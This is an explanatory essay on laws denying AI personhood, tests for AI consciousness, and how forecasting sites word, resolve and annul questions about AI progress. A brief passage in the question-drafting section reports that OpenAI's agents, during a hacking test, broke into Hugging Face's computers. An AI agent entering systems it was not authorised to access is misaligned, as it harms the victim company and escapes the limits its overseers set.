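Responsibility is the main reason lawmakers give for these bills. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's, told SAN that he wanted to stop companies from shifting accidents "onto the AI". But denying personhood to AI doesn't change the rules that limit owners' liability for a company's debts. If the phone-case agent defrauds customers, the customers can sue the company, but limited liability usually protects its owner if the company has no money. A large firm could similarly put a risky agent in a subsidiary with few assets. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, told SAN that whether the parent company is then liable depends on several things, including whether the two companies kept their affairs formally separate.

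### Electronic persons and human inventors

The European Parliament considered the opposite approach in a resolution of February 2017, which asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. The robots would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. The resolution listed this as a long-term option, alongside compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

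More than 150 experts signed an open letter against giving robots legal personhood. One difficulty is that a robot can't pay damages unless someone gives it money, and insurance can provide that money without making the robot a person. The European Commission never proposed the status. In 2020 the European Parliament itself recommended that any new liability rules start by clarifying that AI systems have no legal personality.

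Courts have decided narrower questions by interpreting single words. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied for patents on a food container and a flashing light, and named his AI system DABUS as the inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court rejected the applications because the Patent Act requires an inventor to be an "individual", which it took to mean a human being. The UK Supreme Court also ruled against him in 2023. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), another US appeals court held that copyright requires a human author, partly because the length of copyright usually depends on the author's lifespan.

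These rulings are about inventorship more than personhood. A company is a legal person but can't be an inventor under American law, so making DABUS a legal person would not have been enough. The rulings restrict AI-run companies, such as the one in Boise, in a way that Idaho's statute does not. If that company's agent invents a new hinge with no human contribution, the company can't patent it in the United States, because there is no inventor from whom it could get the rights. The Thaler cases left open how much a human must contribute when people and AI work together.

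Judges can also reach different verdicts from the same text. An Australian judge accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, and five appeal judges unanimously reversed the decision in 2022. South Africa granted Thaler a patent naming DABUS in 2021, but its patent office checks only that the paperwork is in order.

### Looking for evidence of consciousness

None of these laws or rulings required anyone to examine an AI system for signs of experience. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to do that in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*. They assumed that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, whether it happens in a brain or a computer. They then worked out what each leading scientific theory of consciousness would require of a computer system, which gave them 14 "indicator properties".

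Four come from global workspace theory. On this theory, the brain has many specialised processes running in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. The indicators are:

- specialised modules that can work in parallel
- a workspace with limited capacity, so that information has to compete for entry
- broadcast of the workspace's contents to every module
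- attention that lets the system consult different modules in turn during a complex task

To apply the list of indicators, researchers look at how a system is built and trained rather than at what it says about itself, because a language model is trained on many human descriptions of feelings and can imitate them. In a transformer, the layers read from and write to a shared stream of data. That resembles a workspace, but Butlin and colleagues saw no clear bottleneck that would make information compete for entry. They concluded that none of the systems they examined, all from 2023 or earlier, was a strong candidate for consciousness, but that there was no obvious technical barrier to building a system with many of the indicators.

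Butlin and colleagues did not set a cutoff, and it is hard to see how they could have, because some of the theories contradict each other. A system with all four workspace indicators might be conscious according to one theory and not according to another, and a score of nine out of fourteen would add up the requirements of rival theories. The starting assumption could also be wrong, in which case even a system with all fourteen indicators might feel nothing. They claim only that a system with more of the indicators is a better candidate for consciousness. A legislature that wanted to make consciousness a condition of personhood would have to choose the cutoff itself.

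### What a declaration can settle

There are good practical reasons to decide personhood by declaration. An Idaho judge can apply the state's ban without hearing from a neuroscientist, and a company can know in advance that a court won't declare its software a person during a lawsuit. Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, told SAN that if a program were a legal person, the people who built it might argue that they weren't responsible for what it did. Critics also suspect companies of using uncertainty about AI consciousness to deflect oversight.

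These arguments support Utah's kind of law better than Ohio's. A legislature can decide who counts as a legal person, but its vote doesn't change whether a system is conscious. Ohio's bill would forbid anyone to consider an AI system "to possess consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". When asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, the bill's sponsor appealed to the belief that God made humans in his image. The Regulatory Review cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25% to 30% that AI would have some form of inner experience within a decade.

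If an AI system could suffer, denying it personhood and declaring it nonsentient could have different effects. Most states protect animals from cruelty without making them persons, and Utah could arguably do the same for such a system. A law declaring AI "nonsentient" for all purposes would get in the way, because it would officially deny that the system could suffer. Even under Utah's law, the system's lack of legal personhood would not make its suffering matter less morally.

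The Regulatory Review mainly objects that none of these laws has an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review. Legislatures can repeal the laws, so it exaggerates when it describes them as closing the question permanently, but repeal requires someone to raise the subject again. It suggests that the bans should lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a finding by a body such as the National Academies should trigger a review.

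The article also praises Britain for setting up a committee on animal sentience instead of legislating which species qualify, but Britain did both. Its 2022 act covers vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives, and crabs and their relatives, and it lets a minister add other invertebrates. This is a better model for AI than the one the article describes, because it gives a definite answer now and provides a way to change it.

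### Forecasting whether an AI will become a person

A forecast question on personhood has to specify how much recognition is enough. *When will a US court first rule that an AI is legally a person*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, counts a ruling by any US court, even if a higher court later overturns it. The kind of personhood that companies have is enough.

Requiring a court ruling works well to exclude symbolic recognition. In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced that it had granted citizenship to a robot called Sophia, but it never published any documents to support the claim. A similar announcement by an American governor would not count, because no court would have ruled. However, a court ruling would count even if it were later overturned. An Argentine court held that an orangutan named Sandra was a nonhuman person, and an appeals court later vacated that part of the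 decision. An equivalent American ruling about an AI would settle the question as soon as the first court made it.

The question is harder to settle if a court creates a new category of "AI persons" with only some rights. The outcome then depends on whether they have "the majority of rights" of other legal persons. The examples given include making contracts, suing, being sued and owning property, but there is no agreed list of rights to count from, as Kurki's theory would predict. An AI that could do three of those four things would have most of the example rights, but a company has many others and an adult human has even more. Whoever settles the question has to judge whether the AI has a majority.

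Other questions avoid the counting by asking about something narrower. Manifold's *Will some AIs have a right to own property* covers a single right, and traders give a 29% chance that some AIs will have it in the United States before 2050. Manifold's *When will US Supreme Court hear a case on AI legal personhood?* can resolve once the court agrees to hear a suitable case. That is easy to check, but the court could still rule against the AI.

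*Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, a question set on the forecasting site Metaculus, included a broader question about whether any part of the United States would give AI legal rights, or protect it from abuse, by the end of 2034. An early community forecast was 22%. A law against abusing AI systems could be enough for a yes, and animals have had that kind of protection for two centuries without becoming persons, so the 22% is not the chance of AI personhood.

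## Forecast questions: writing them, closing them and annulling them

A forecast is useful only if people can later agree on whether it was right, and some published predictions give them no way to tell. The investor Nathan Benaich ended his *State of AI Report 2026*, published on 8 October, with nine predictions for the following twelve months, the last of which was "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that Benaich did not define AGI. Benaich grades his predictions every year and counts one with several conditions as right only if all of them are met, but "AGI 2027" states no conditions to check. He graded two of the previous year's ten predictions as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

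### Drafting a question

Metaculus compares a question's resolution criteria to a legal contract, because forecasters who take part accept them as the basis for their scores. Anyone with an account can propose a question, and moderators help edit it before it opens.

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell question writers to define their terms, name an authoritative source and decide borderline cases in advance. Definitions can greatly change a forecast. One would-be forecaster, who had seen only the headline of a question about AI-created songs, put the probability anywhere from 5% to 80%, depending on whether a song counts if people compose it and an AI sings it, or if an AI writes a first draft and people rework it.

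Question writers should also add fallback criteria, such as a second source in case the first stops publishing. Metaculus rejects questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they are important enough to justify the work. This favours questions that someone can settle by looking up a number or an announcement.

The guidelines also recommend the psychologist Philip Tetlock's test of whether a clairvoyant could say definitely if the criteria had been met. They cite "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as one example of a question that does not easily pass. A clairvoyant could have foreseen every command that OpenAI's agents ran during the Hugging Face break-in and still not known whether attacking was a new goal or just a way to do well on the hacking test that OpenAI had set them.

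Metaculus suggests replacing such a question with several narrower ones. A clairvoyant could say whether an AI agent will enter another company's computers without permission, and whether its developer will state that nobody told the agent to do so, but neither answer would establish whether the agent had a goal of its own.

### Six ways to get a question wrong

*Best practices for question writing*, part of a guide called the AI Forecasting Dictionary, lists six common failures.

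| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | A term has several meanings | "AGI", or "hardcoded knowledge" |
| Underspecification | The criteria do not cover a possible outcome | A study finds that software transcribes speech better than people in some fields but worse in most |
| Spurious resolution | An event fits the wording but not the purpose | A government nationalises Ford to make cars, and Ford's self-driving research makes it an "AI lab" |
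| Trivial pathway | Something unrelated to the subject decides the outcome | A superhuman player of the game Angry Birds depends on whether anyone bothers to build one |
| Failed parameter tuning | A badly chosen number makes the answer uninteresting | "100% of jobs" waits for a few odd jobs that "99.999%" would ignore |
| Bad incentives | The best-scoring forecast is not the honest one | Nobody will be around to lose points for a low forecast that the world will end |

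Careful wording can prevent ambiguity and underspecification, but it does little about a trivial pathway. Even if the Angry Birds question had flawless criteria, its forecasters would mostly be estimating how many capable people care about a small yearly competition. The forecast would therefore be a misleading measure of how well AI handles physical reasoning.

### Changes to an open question

Metaculus strongly discourages changes once a question has opened, because people have already forecast on the original wording. Its administrators may still clarify a question if it is new, if its criteria contradict each other, or if they can add detail without much changing the meaning. When a source disappears, they try to find an equivalent unless the question's text rules that out. They apply a higher standard of evidence to complaints about unclear wording that nobody raised while the question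 was open.

Administrators also resolve the questions, although Metaculus assigns some important ones to named individuals or panels. Administrators can later correct a resolution that was wrong given the information available at the time.

### Ambiguous or annulled

A yes-or-no question on Metaculus can end as Yes, No, Ambiguous or Annulled. Forecasters receive no score for the last two. Metaculus resolves a question as ambiguous when the facts are unclear, for instance because news reports conflict. It annuls a question when the facts are clear but the text doesn't cover them, or when one of the question's assumptions turned out to be false. Until April 2023 it used "Ambiguous" for both.

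A Metaculus question asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of releasing it, and it resolved No. The same question about GPT-6 Astra would have been much harder to resolve. Nobody disputes that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally thought AGI had arrived, but his personal opinion may not count as a claim by the company. If the question's text had no rule for this, annulling it would be reasonable. If Brockman had instead spoken at a private meeting and the people there gave conflicting accounts, the right resolution would be Ambiguous.

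The distinction between ambiguity and annulment can be hard to apply. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) concerned an annual contest for humanlike chatbots. The organisers had already discontinued the contest when the question opened, but five forecasters still gave a median date of July 2031. Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous in March 2025. The loss of an expected source is one of its standard reasons for doing so, but there is also a good case for annulment, because the facts were clear and the question was based on the assumption that the prize would continue.

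Wherever possible, Metaculus follows a reasonable interpretation of the written criteria. It argues that if two careful readers reach different reasonable interpretations, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own. The combined forecast is also less informative, because it mixes answers to two questions. But this policy allows spurious resolutions. If the criteria really did count Ford as an AI lab, the nationalisation question would have to resolve Yes, whatever its author intended.

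### How annulment distorts a forecast

Metaculus's scoring normally rewards people for reporting the probability they believe. This can fail if annulment is more likely after one outcome than after the other.

Suppose an event has probability p. Administrators annul the question with probability a if the event happens, and with probability b if it doesn't. The question then resolves Yes with probability p(1 − a) and No with probability (1 − p)(1 − b). An annulled question has no effect on anyone's score, so the best forecast, q, is the share of Yes among the outcomes that count:

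q = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

Take a question on whether any model will score at least 90% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 by a certain date, with no mention of the harness. A forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that some model will reach 90% with at least one harness. If that happens, the forecaster sees a 50% chance that the model will fall short with another harness and that administrators will annul the question. If no model reaches 90% with any harness, the question simply resolves No. So p = 0.4, a = 0.5 and b = 0, which gives

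q = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25

The forecaster thinks the probability is 40% but expects to score best by entering 25%. A reader who takes 25% to be the forecaster's real estimate will underestimate AI progress, even though every forecaster behaved sensibly.

| Chance of the event (p) | Annulled if it happens (a) | Annulled if it doesn't (b) | Best forecast (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
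| 40% | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 40% | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 40% | 0% | 50% | 57% |
| 1% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The second row has no distortion despite a high rate of annulment, because only the difference between a and b matters. The best forecast's odds are the true odds multiplied by (1 − a)/(1 − b). A reader who knew a and b could calculate p from the forecast, but a and b are usually guesses about how an administrator will handle a case that nobody foresaw.

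The last row is an extreme case of a problem Metaculus warns about, in which a question can realistically end only as Yes or Annulled. Suppose a question asks whether any AI company secretly trained a model above a certain size last year. A leak could prove that one did, but hardly anything could prove that none did. If administrators annul the question whenever there is no leak, only Yes can be scored, so everyone should forecast 100%, however unlikely the secret training is. The author can fix this by making the question resolve No unless a major newspaper reports such a model by a given date. The forecast then depends on the chance of discovery as well as the chance that a company trained such a model.

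### Metaculus's two AGI questions

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI, both opened in 2020. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* has easier tests than *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Each requires one system to pass four tests, and a bundle of programs that each specialise in one test doesn't count.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
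| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and sound |
| Language or knowledge | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, which test what a word such as "it" refers to | Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a broad set of exam questions |
| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics exam, working from images of the pages | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
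| Action | Learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from its instructions |

At some point between July and October 2026, Metaculus gave median dates of 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI. Both questions were still open then. Several other questions measure time from the arrival of AGI. One of them, on the number of months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, can't resolve until the question on weakly general AI does.

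The forecast date for AGI can vary greatly with the definition. LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters, defines AGI as outperforming the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the human cost. Lee reports that LEAP's median forecast, from a survey in April and May 2026, was 2050. In June, the median for Metaculus's weak question was 2028. Having different forecasters may explain part of the 22-year gap, but a system could also pass all four of the weak question's tests and still fall far short of LEAP's definition.

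### A median that stayed two years away

The median forecast for the weak question was 2050 in early 2020, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. It later came as early as January 2026, then began to get later again.

| Date of the forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | 24 months |
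| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 22 months |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 months |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | 25 months |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 24 months |
| Between July and October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 11 to 14 months |

Between December 2024 and June 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus moved from December 2026 to June 2028, a delay of about a month every month. One would expect this if the outcome depended on whether somebody got round to running the tests, but it is odd for a question about technology that was improving throughout. If there is a 29% chance each year that somebody runs the tests, the median is always two years away, however long people have waited.

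The Loebner prize is the most likely problem. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* explained in 2023 that the contest had dropped its judges in 2019 and then ended. In the older finals, four judges each questioned every chatbot for 25 minutes, alongside a human, and a bot had to fool half of the judges to win silver. Even a perfect imitation would often lose, because if each judge can only guess, the chance of fooling at least two of the four is 11/16, or 69%.

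The question requires only a test of the same type as the prize's, not a revival of the prize itself, but people disagree about what counts as the same type. In one controlled study, participants chatted for five minutes with GPT-4.5 and another person, and picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Blockchain.News' *GPT45 AI News List* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted this criterion as met, along with the Winograd and SAT ones, leaving only Montezuma's Revenge. But Metaculus's administrators had clarified that they want an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. The study's five-minute chats with ordinary participants are a much weaker test than 100 minutes with judges who are looking for flaws.

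Some forecasters may not have taken that clarification into account. In October 2025, the median forecast was May 2029 for Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) and October 2027 for the weak AGI question. The weak AGI question requires a system to pass four tests, including the Loebner test, so the dates are consistent only if the Loebner test is considerably easier than a "long, informed, adversarial" one. The two questions also had different forecasters, about 1,700 on weak AGI and 175 on the long Turing test.

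Montezuma's Revenge is another test that few developers have a reason to run. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) allows less than 30 minutes of play, compared with 100 hours in the AGI question. Its 61 forecasters once had a median forecast of January 2026, so they did not expect the game itself to be an obstacle for long.

Tests that nobody has run can't explain all of the movement, though. According to Metaculus, the median for general AI moved from April 2030 in February 2025 to June 2033 in October. Waiting for a test would add far less than three years in eight months, so forecasters had probably become more pessimistic about the technology too. After June 2026, the weak median moved nearly ten months earlier, although nobody had brought back the Loebner prize, so the missing contest doesn't explain that change. It is a good explanation for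 why the weak question was still open and a plausible one for the steady two-year distance.

Forecasters also disagreed widely in June. Metaculus showed a 25% chance of a date before 11 November 2026, less than five months away, and a 25% chance of one after March 2032. This may be because some forecasters thought existing models already met the criteria and only a demonstration was needed, while others expected the full adversarial test to take years.

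The general question can avoid this problem because it can resolve on a confident and credible statement by developers that their system meets the criteria. But developers have little commercial reason to say that their system can assemble a model car.

### Borrowing a company's own rating

A question about dangerous AI could use a developer's own risk rating as its criterion. The ratings are public, so an administrator can look one up in a minute. But forecasters would then have to predict what the company will decide and publish, which may differ from what its model can do.

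A question asking whether OpenAI would rate a model High for cybersecurity by the end of March 2026 would have resolved Yes in February because of GPT-5.3-Codex, although OpenAI gave it that rating only as a precaution. OpenAI published no rating for the unreleased model in the Hugging Face break-in, so a question about that model's rating would have resolved No at its deadline, even if critics were right to call the model Critical.

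A question about a Critical rating by 31 August 2026 would have been even harder to resolve. Astra's rating was still precautionary on that date and became firm a day later, so the answer would have depended on whether precautionary ratings counted. One extra clause in the question would have settled this, but without it administrators might well have had to annul the question.

Companies can also change the scale. OpenAI's framework used to cover persuasion, but the company dropped that category in April 2025. If someone had written a question in January about that year's persuasion rating, the question's main assumption would have failed within four months.

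Questions about benchmark scores depend less on a company's judgment, provided they specify the harness. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey that asked people to predict scores on five benchmarks related to AI research. Each answer could be compared with a published number, and the review finds that the median forecast was mostly accurate.

### When the forecaster is also the judge

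Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, wrote predictions for 2026 at a "low end" and a "high end" of difficulty, and revisited them later that year in *Hurtling through 2026*. She asked two AI models, Sol and Fable, for their opinions, and both answered that her low-end prediction about making a game from a one-paragraph prompt had probably already come true. They cited visual novels (illustrated story games) that their makers advertise as almost entirely AI-made.

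Cotra doubted that most of those games came from a single paragraph with no further human work. They make the prediction true only on a loose reading. She also thought that a model with a good general-purpose harness could probably make a game that met the strict version. A forecast question that required a demonstration would still have to stay open until someone made such a game.

The high-end prediction required either a text adventure with at least ten hours of play that Cotra considered as good as the well-regarded *Counterfeit Monkey*, or a visual novel she considered clearly better than another favourite. The models' answers agreed that this had not happened. A clairvoyant could foresee Cotra's verdict, so the criterion technically passes Tetlock's test, but other forecasters would have to predict her taste in games.

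Some of her other predictions need much less interpretation. For example, she predicted that an AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Even this prediction needs a rule for deciding which problem is hardest, such as picking the one on which human contestants scored the fewest points.

### Letting AI write and settle the questions

This drafting and checking takes time, which limits how many questions researchers can use to test AI forecasters. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) gave the work to AI agents that could search the web.

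The agents began with 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, and proposed up to seven rough questions for each. Other agents added precise resolution criteria. Separate checkers then graded each question on quality, ambiguity and whether an agent could resolve it, and a question needed the top grade on all three. Of 14,073 candidates, 1,499 remained after grading and the removal of duplicates. All concerned events between October and December 2025.

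In January 2026, three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro researched the answers. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 gave a further answer on the 131 questions where their answers differed. The system resolved 436 questions as Yes and 1,058 as No, and annulled five.

To check the results, an expert forecaster carefully resolved a random sample of 100 questions. Three should have been annulled because the required data was unavailable, in one case because of a US government shutdown. The system had annulled one of these but resolved the other two. It had also resolved two valid questions incorrectly, for a total of four errors.

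From these counts, Bosse and colleagues estimated that about 96% of the questions were sound and that the system resolved about 95% correctly. Both estimates are slightly lower than the raw counts of 97 and 96 out of 100 because the method initially treats every possible error rate as equally likely. For annulment, it adds one to the three cases and two to the hundred questions, which gives 4/102, or 3.9%.

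Bosse and colleagues compare this with an annulment rate of about 8% on Metaculus and conclude that their questions are at least as good. The evidence for that is weak, because they checked only 100 questions and the 95% interval for their own rate, 1.1% to 8.4%, includes 8%. They also asked outside forecasters to rate 149 of the questions, and the forecasters rejected 12, again about 8%, as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

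The two sets of questions also differ in difficulty. Some Metaculus questions stay open for decades, during which sources can disappear and assumptions can fail. The automated questions lasted about three months, and the checkers had removed any that looked hard to resolve. The questions covered subjects such as measles cases, bond yields and court filings, and none of the twelve main topics was AI. The study is good evidence that agents can write short-term questions about well-documented events, but it doesn't show that they could draft a workable question about AGI.

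The system was weakest at recognising questions that needed to be annulled. It found five. If 3% of the questions needed annulment, as in the sample, the full set contained about 45. Gemini on its own would have annulled none. Bosse and colleagues observed that Gemini tended to accept search results without checking whether the question's criteria allowed those sources.

The agents also struggled to establish that something obscure had not happened. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they relied on ordinary web searches, which found no report of it. A reliable answer required searching the sanctions database. Careful human resolvers with AI help took an average of 13 minutes per question, and up to 55 minutes on the slowest ones. Metaculus allows its administrators 15 minutes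 per question.

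## Who decides, and when discretion helps or hurts

Two deciders can judge the same event differently. Traders on two prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, bet on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform in the Super Bowl halftime show in February 2026. She danced on stage, but viewers could not tell whether she was singing. Fortune (2026) reports that Kalshi found the outcome ambiguous and settled at the last price before it paused trading, 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No. Polymarket resolved its market as Yes, which some traders disputed. One trader complained to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American regulator of such markets.

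Both companies were using discretion, the freedom to reach a verdict that the written criteria do not determine. Whether discretion helps or hurts depends largely on who has it.

| Decider | What binds them | What they gain from a verdict | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus administrators | The written criteria and the site's policies | Nothing directly | Any user can complain, and administrators can change the result |
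| Metaculus Resolution Council | The question's text | Usually nothing | No separate appeal |
| Question author on Manifold | Their own text and their reputation | Play money, if they have bet | Traders can protest, and the site's staff can step in |
| Token holders voting on Polymarket disputes | Polymarket's rules and clarifications | Tokens from the losing voters, and winnings from their own bets | Nobody, though Polymarket once refunded traders |
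| Named arbiter of a private bet | Whatever the bettors agreed | Nothing, or a fee | Nobody, unless the bettors arranged it |
| Regulator | Statute and required procedures | Credit or blame, but no payment | The affected company, in court |
| Court | Statute and earlier decisions | No payment | The losing side, to a higher court |

Metaculus reserves its Resolution Councils for questions that might be among the most important 1% on the site. A council is a person or group, named in the question's criteria, who picks the answer that best fits the question, which makes an ambiguous result less likely. A council could also judge something that nobody has demonstrated, such as whether current AI could beat people at Angry Birds if someone put in the work to build a player. But forecasters then have to predict the council's opinion as well as the technology.

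On Manifold, whoever writes a question normally resolves it. Experienced traders ask the author in the comments how a particular case would be treated, or check the author's old posts for hints. The price of a vague question about chemical weapons in Ukraine may therefore depend partly on its author's sympathies. This does little harm when a few friends are betting play money.

Regulators and courts are slower, but they usually have to give reasons that others can review. If the European Commission designates a model that is below the compute threshold, the provider can challenge the decision in court. In Australia, five judges overturned the ruling that had accepted the AI system DABUS as an inventor. A company that rates its own model under its own safety framework faces no such review unless the dispute reaches a regulator or a court.

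### How token holders settle a bet

Polymarket sends its hardest cases to the holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes a procedure that treats a proposed answer as correct unless somebody objects:

1. Someone proposes an answer and puts up a deposit.
2. Others have between two hours and two days to challenge it. If nobody does, the answer stands.
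3. After a second challenge, token holders vote over 48 to 96 hours, with one vote per token.
4. Voters on the losing side forfeit part of their stake to the winners.

Polymarket says that only 0.21% of its markets went to a vote over twelve months, a figure reported in *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026). There were still 354 votes in March 2026 alone, and Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) put the trading volume in disputed events at about $972 million.

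Polymarket argues that penalizing voters on the losing side discourages them from voting against a verifiable outcome. However, the penalty falls on the minority even when it is right. Voters can expect each other to tell the truth if the facts are plain, but if the wording is unclear, the safest vote is the one others seem likely to choose.

Many voters also have bets on the outcome. Devor took a random sample of 50 disputes and found that 36 involved people voting on markets in which they had money, always in the direction of their bet. According to The Defiant (2026), a Wall Street Journal investigation found voters with such a stake in only about one dispute in five, but also found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputes. The two counts may differ because the newspapers used different samples or matched accounts differently, but even the lower one would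 be scandalous in a court.

Someone who sincerely thinks the answer is Yes would both bet and vote that way, so a vote that matches a bet doesn't prove dishonesty. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Devor that the conflicted votes had not changed any results. He also told DL News that voters want to protect their tokens, which would become worthless if people stopped trusting the system. That argument is convincing for a voter with many tokens and no bets, but a voter with $10,000 in tokens and a $100,000 bet would gain from a crooked verdict even if it halved the token's price.

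The system's designers intended that buying enough tokens to control a vote would cost more than anyone could gain from it. In May 2026 all UMA tokens were worth about $46 million, less than a fifth of the trading volume in one disputed market the year before. Volume overstates what a bettor can win, because the same shares change hands many times. Buying enough tokens to control a vote would also push up their price. But an attacker needs a majority only of the tokens that people vote with.

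Polymarket can also sway the vote. In March 2026 traders bet about $12 million on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping that month. Trump told reporters that they had talked about the Iran war, but Chinese state media did not confirm a March conversation. The price of Yes rose to 96.5 cents after someone with about a tenth of the votes announced a Yes vote. Polymarket then declared that credible reporting had not reached a consensus, dozens of voters switched sides, and the market resolved No. Two of the people who voted No had bets on No.

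Kalshi makes the final decision itself and says it prevents disputes by writing contracts that cover every possible event, but the Cardi B market shows how hard that is. Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* reports that Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, was more candid in March 2026, when he called his company's process "messy".

Some researchers want language models to settle more of these cases. Wen and colleagues tested whether models with web access could match the quality of UMA's decisions, and *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* would leave only truly ambiguous cases to people. A model has no tokens or bets at stake, but one made by OpenAI or a rival is an awkward judge of whether OpenAI has built AGI.

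### One olympiad, different verdicts

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that this was just enough for a gold medal. The olympiad's president confirmed Google's score of 35 out of 42. OpenAI had not entered the official assessment and had three former medallists grade its model's answers.

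Polymarket had a market on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in 2025. Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket's trades, lists 929 traders and about $1 million in volume. Under the opening rule, the market would resolve Yes if any AI got a gold medal in the olympiad by the end of the year. The rules then named two sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad, which are competitions for AI systems separate from the olympiad. The market would resolve Yes if either source showed that an AI had "won the challenge/prize".

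The July results didn't win either one. The Grand Challenge requires formal proofs that a computer can check, while both companies' models wrote theirs in ordinary language. The other competition's grand prize is for a publicly shared model, and neither company had released its model.

A reasonable argument for Yes is that the first sentence is about the olympiad, and the rules don't make winning one of the other competitions the only way to show that an AI has succeeded. The argument for No is that the author named two sources and neither had announced a winner. A literal reader could add that no AI got a medal, only a score that would have earned one. Traders expected a No resolution, with No at 99.9 cents and Yes at 0.1 cents in the last trades.

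Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad by the end of 2025?* resolved Yes on the mathematics part, a decision made by the question's author. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved No. The two verdicts are consistent because the second question required that some members of the public could run the model. The gap between Manifold's Yes and Polymarket's price is harder to justify to anyone who read only the headlines.

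The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had also publicly estimated the chance that an AI would win IMO gold by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. According to a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he would concede if an AI won gold, whether it worked in formal or ordinary language. Two people who know each other can settle such a point in a sentence, but any clarification on Polymarket would have taken money from some of the 929 traders and given it to others.

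Polymarket used the same two sources for its 2026 market, where Yes traded at 82 cents at one point, according to Struct. The price alone doesn't show whether those traders expected one of the two competitions to announce a winner or expected voters to read the rules more loosely this time.

### The letter of a question and its intent

Metaculus treats resolution criteria like a contract and favours a question's literal wording. Background information matters only in rare cases. This protects forecasters who read carefully, and nobody has to guess what the question's author meant.

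David Manheim, a researcher who has written about forecasting rules, argues that a question's intent should have a larger role. He would use it to choose between interpretations when the wording seems ambiguous, but would follow clear wording even if the result disappoints the question's author.

Manheim illustrates the problem with a question about whether Democrats would pass a particular gun bill, H.R. 2280, with 51 votes in the Senate. The question is very precise, but it would resolve No if Congress passed the same measures in another bill. He prefers to ask whether Congress will enact "a bill such as H.R.2280" that limits or bans straw purchases, in which one person buys a gun for another. He admits that this version is harder to resolve, but its borderline cases are about gun policy rather than parliamentary procedure.

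One forecaster objected that wording can be clear to some people and unclear to others. The IMO market has this problem, because Manheim's rule covers how to resolve an ambiguity but doesn't settle whether there is one. Under the rule, someone who thinks the two named sources are clearly the only ones that count would resolve No. Someone who finds the relation between the sentences ambiguous would go by the intent, which was presumably to ask whether AI had reached gold-medal standard, and resolve Yes.

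In practice, Metaculus is closer to Manheim than the contract comparison suggests. One of its examples is a question on whether a nuclear detonation will occur in a Japanese city by 2030. The 1945 bombings might count literally, but Metaculus uses common sense and takes the question to mean a new detonation. Its policy is to replace a source that disappears, or one that proves inadequate if the question uses it only to approximate the truth. Under that policy, the IMO's own confirmation might have replaced the two AI competitions.

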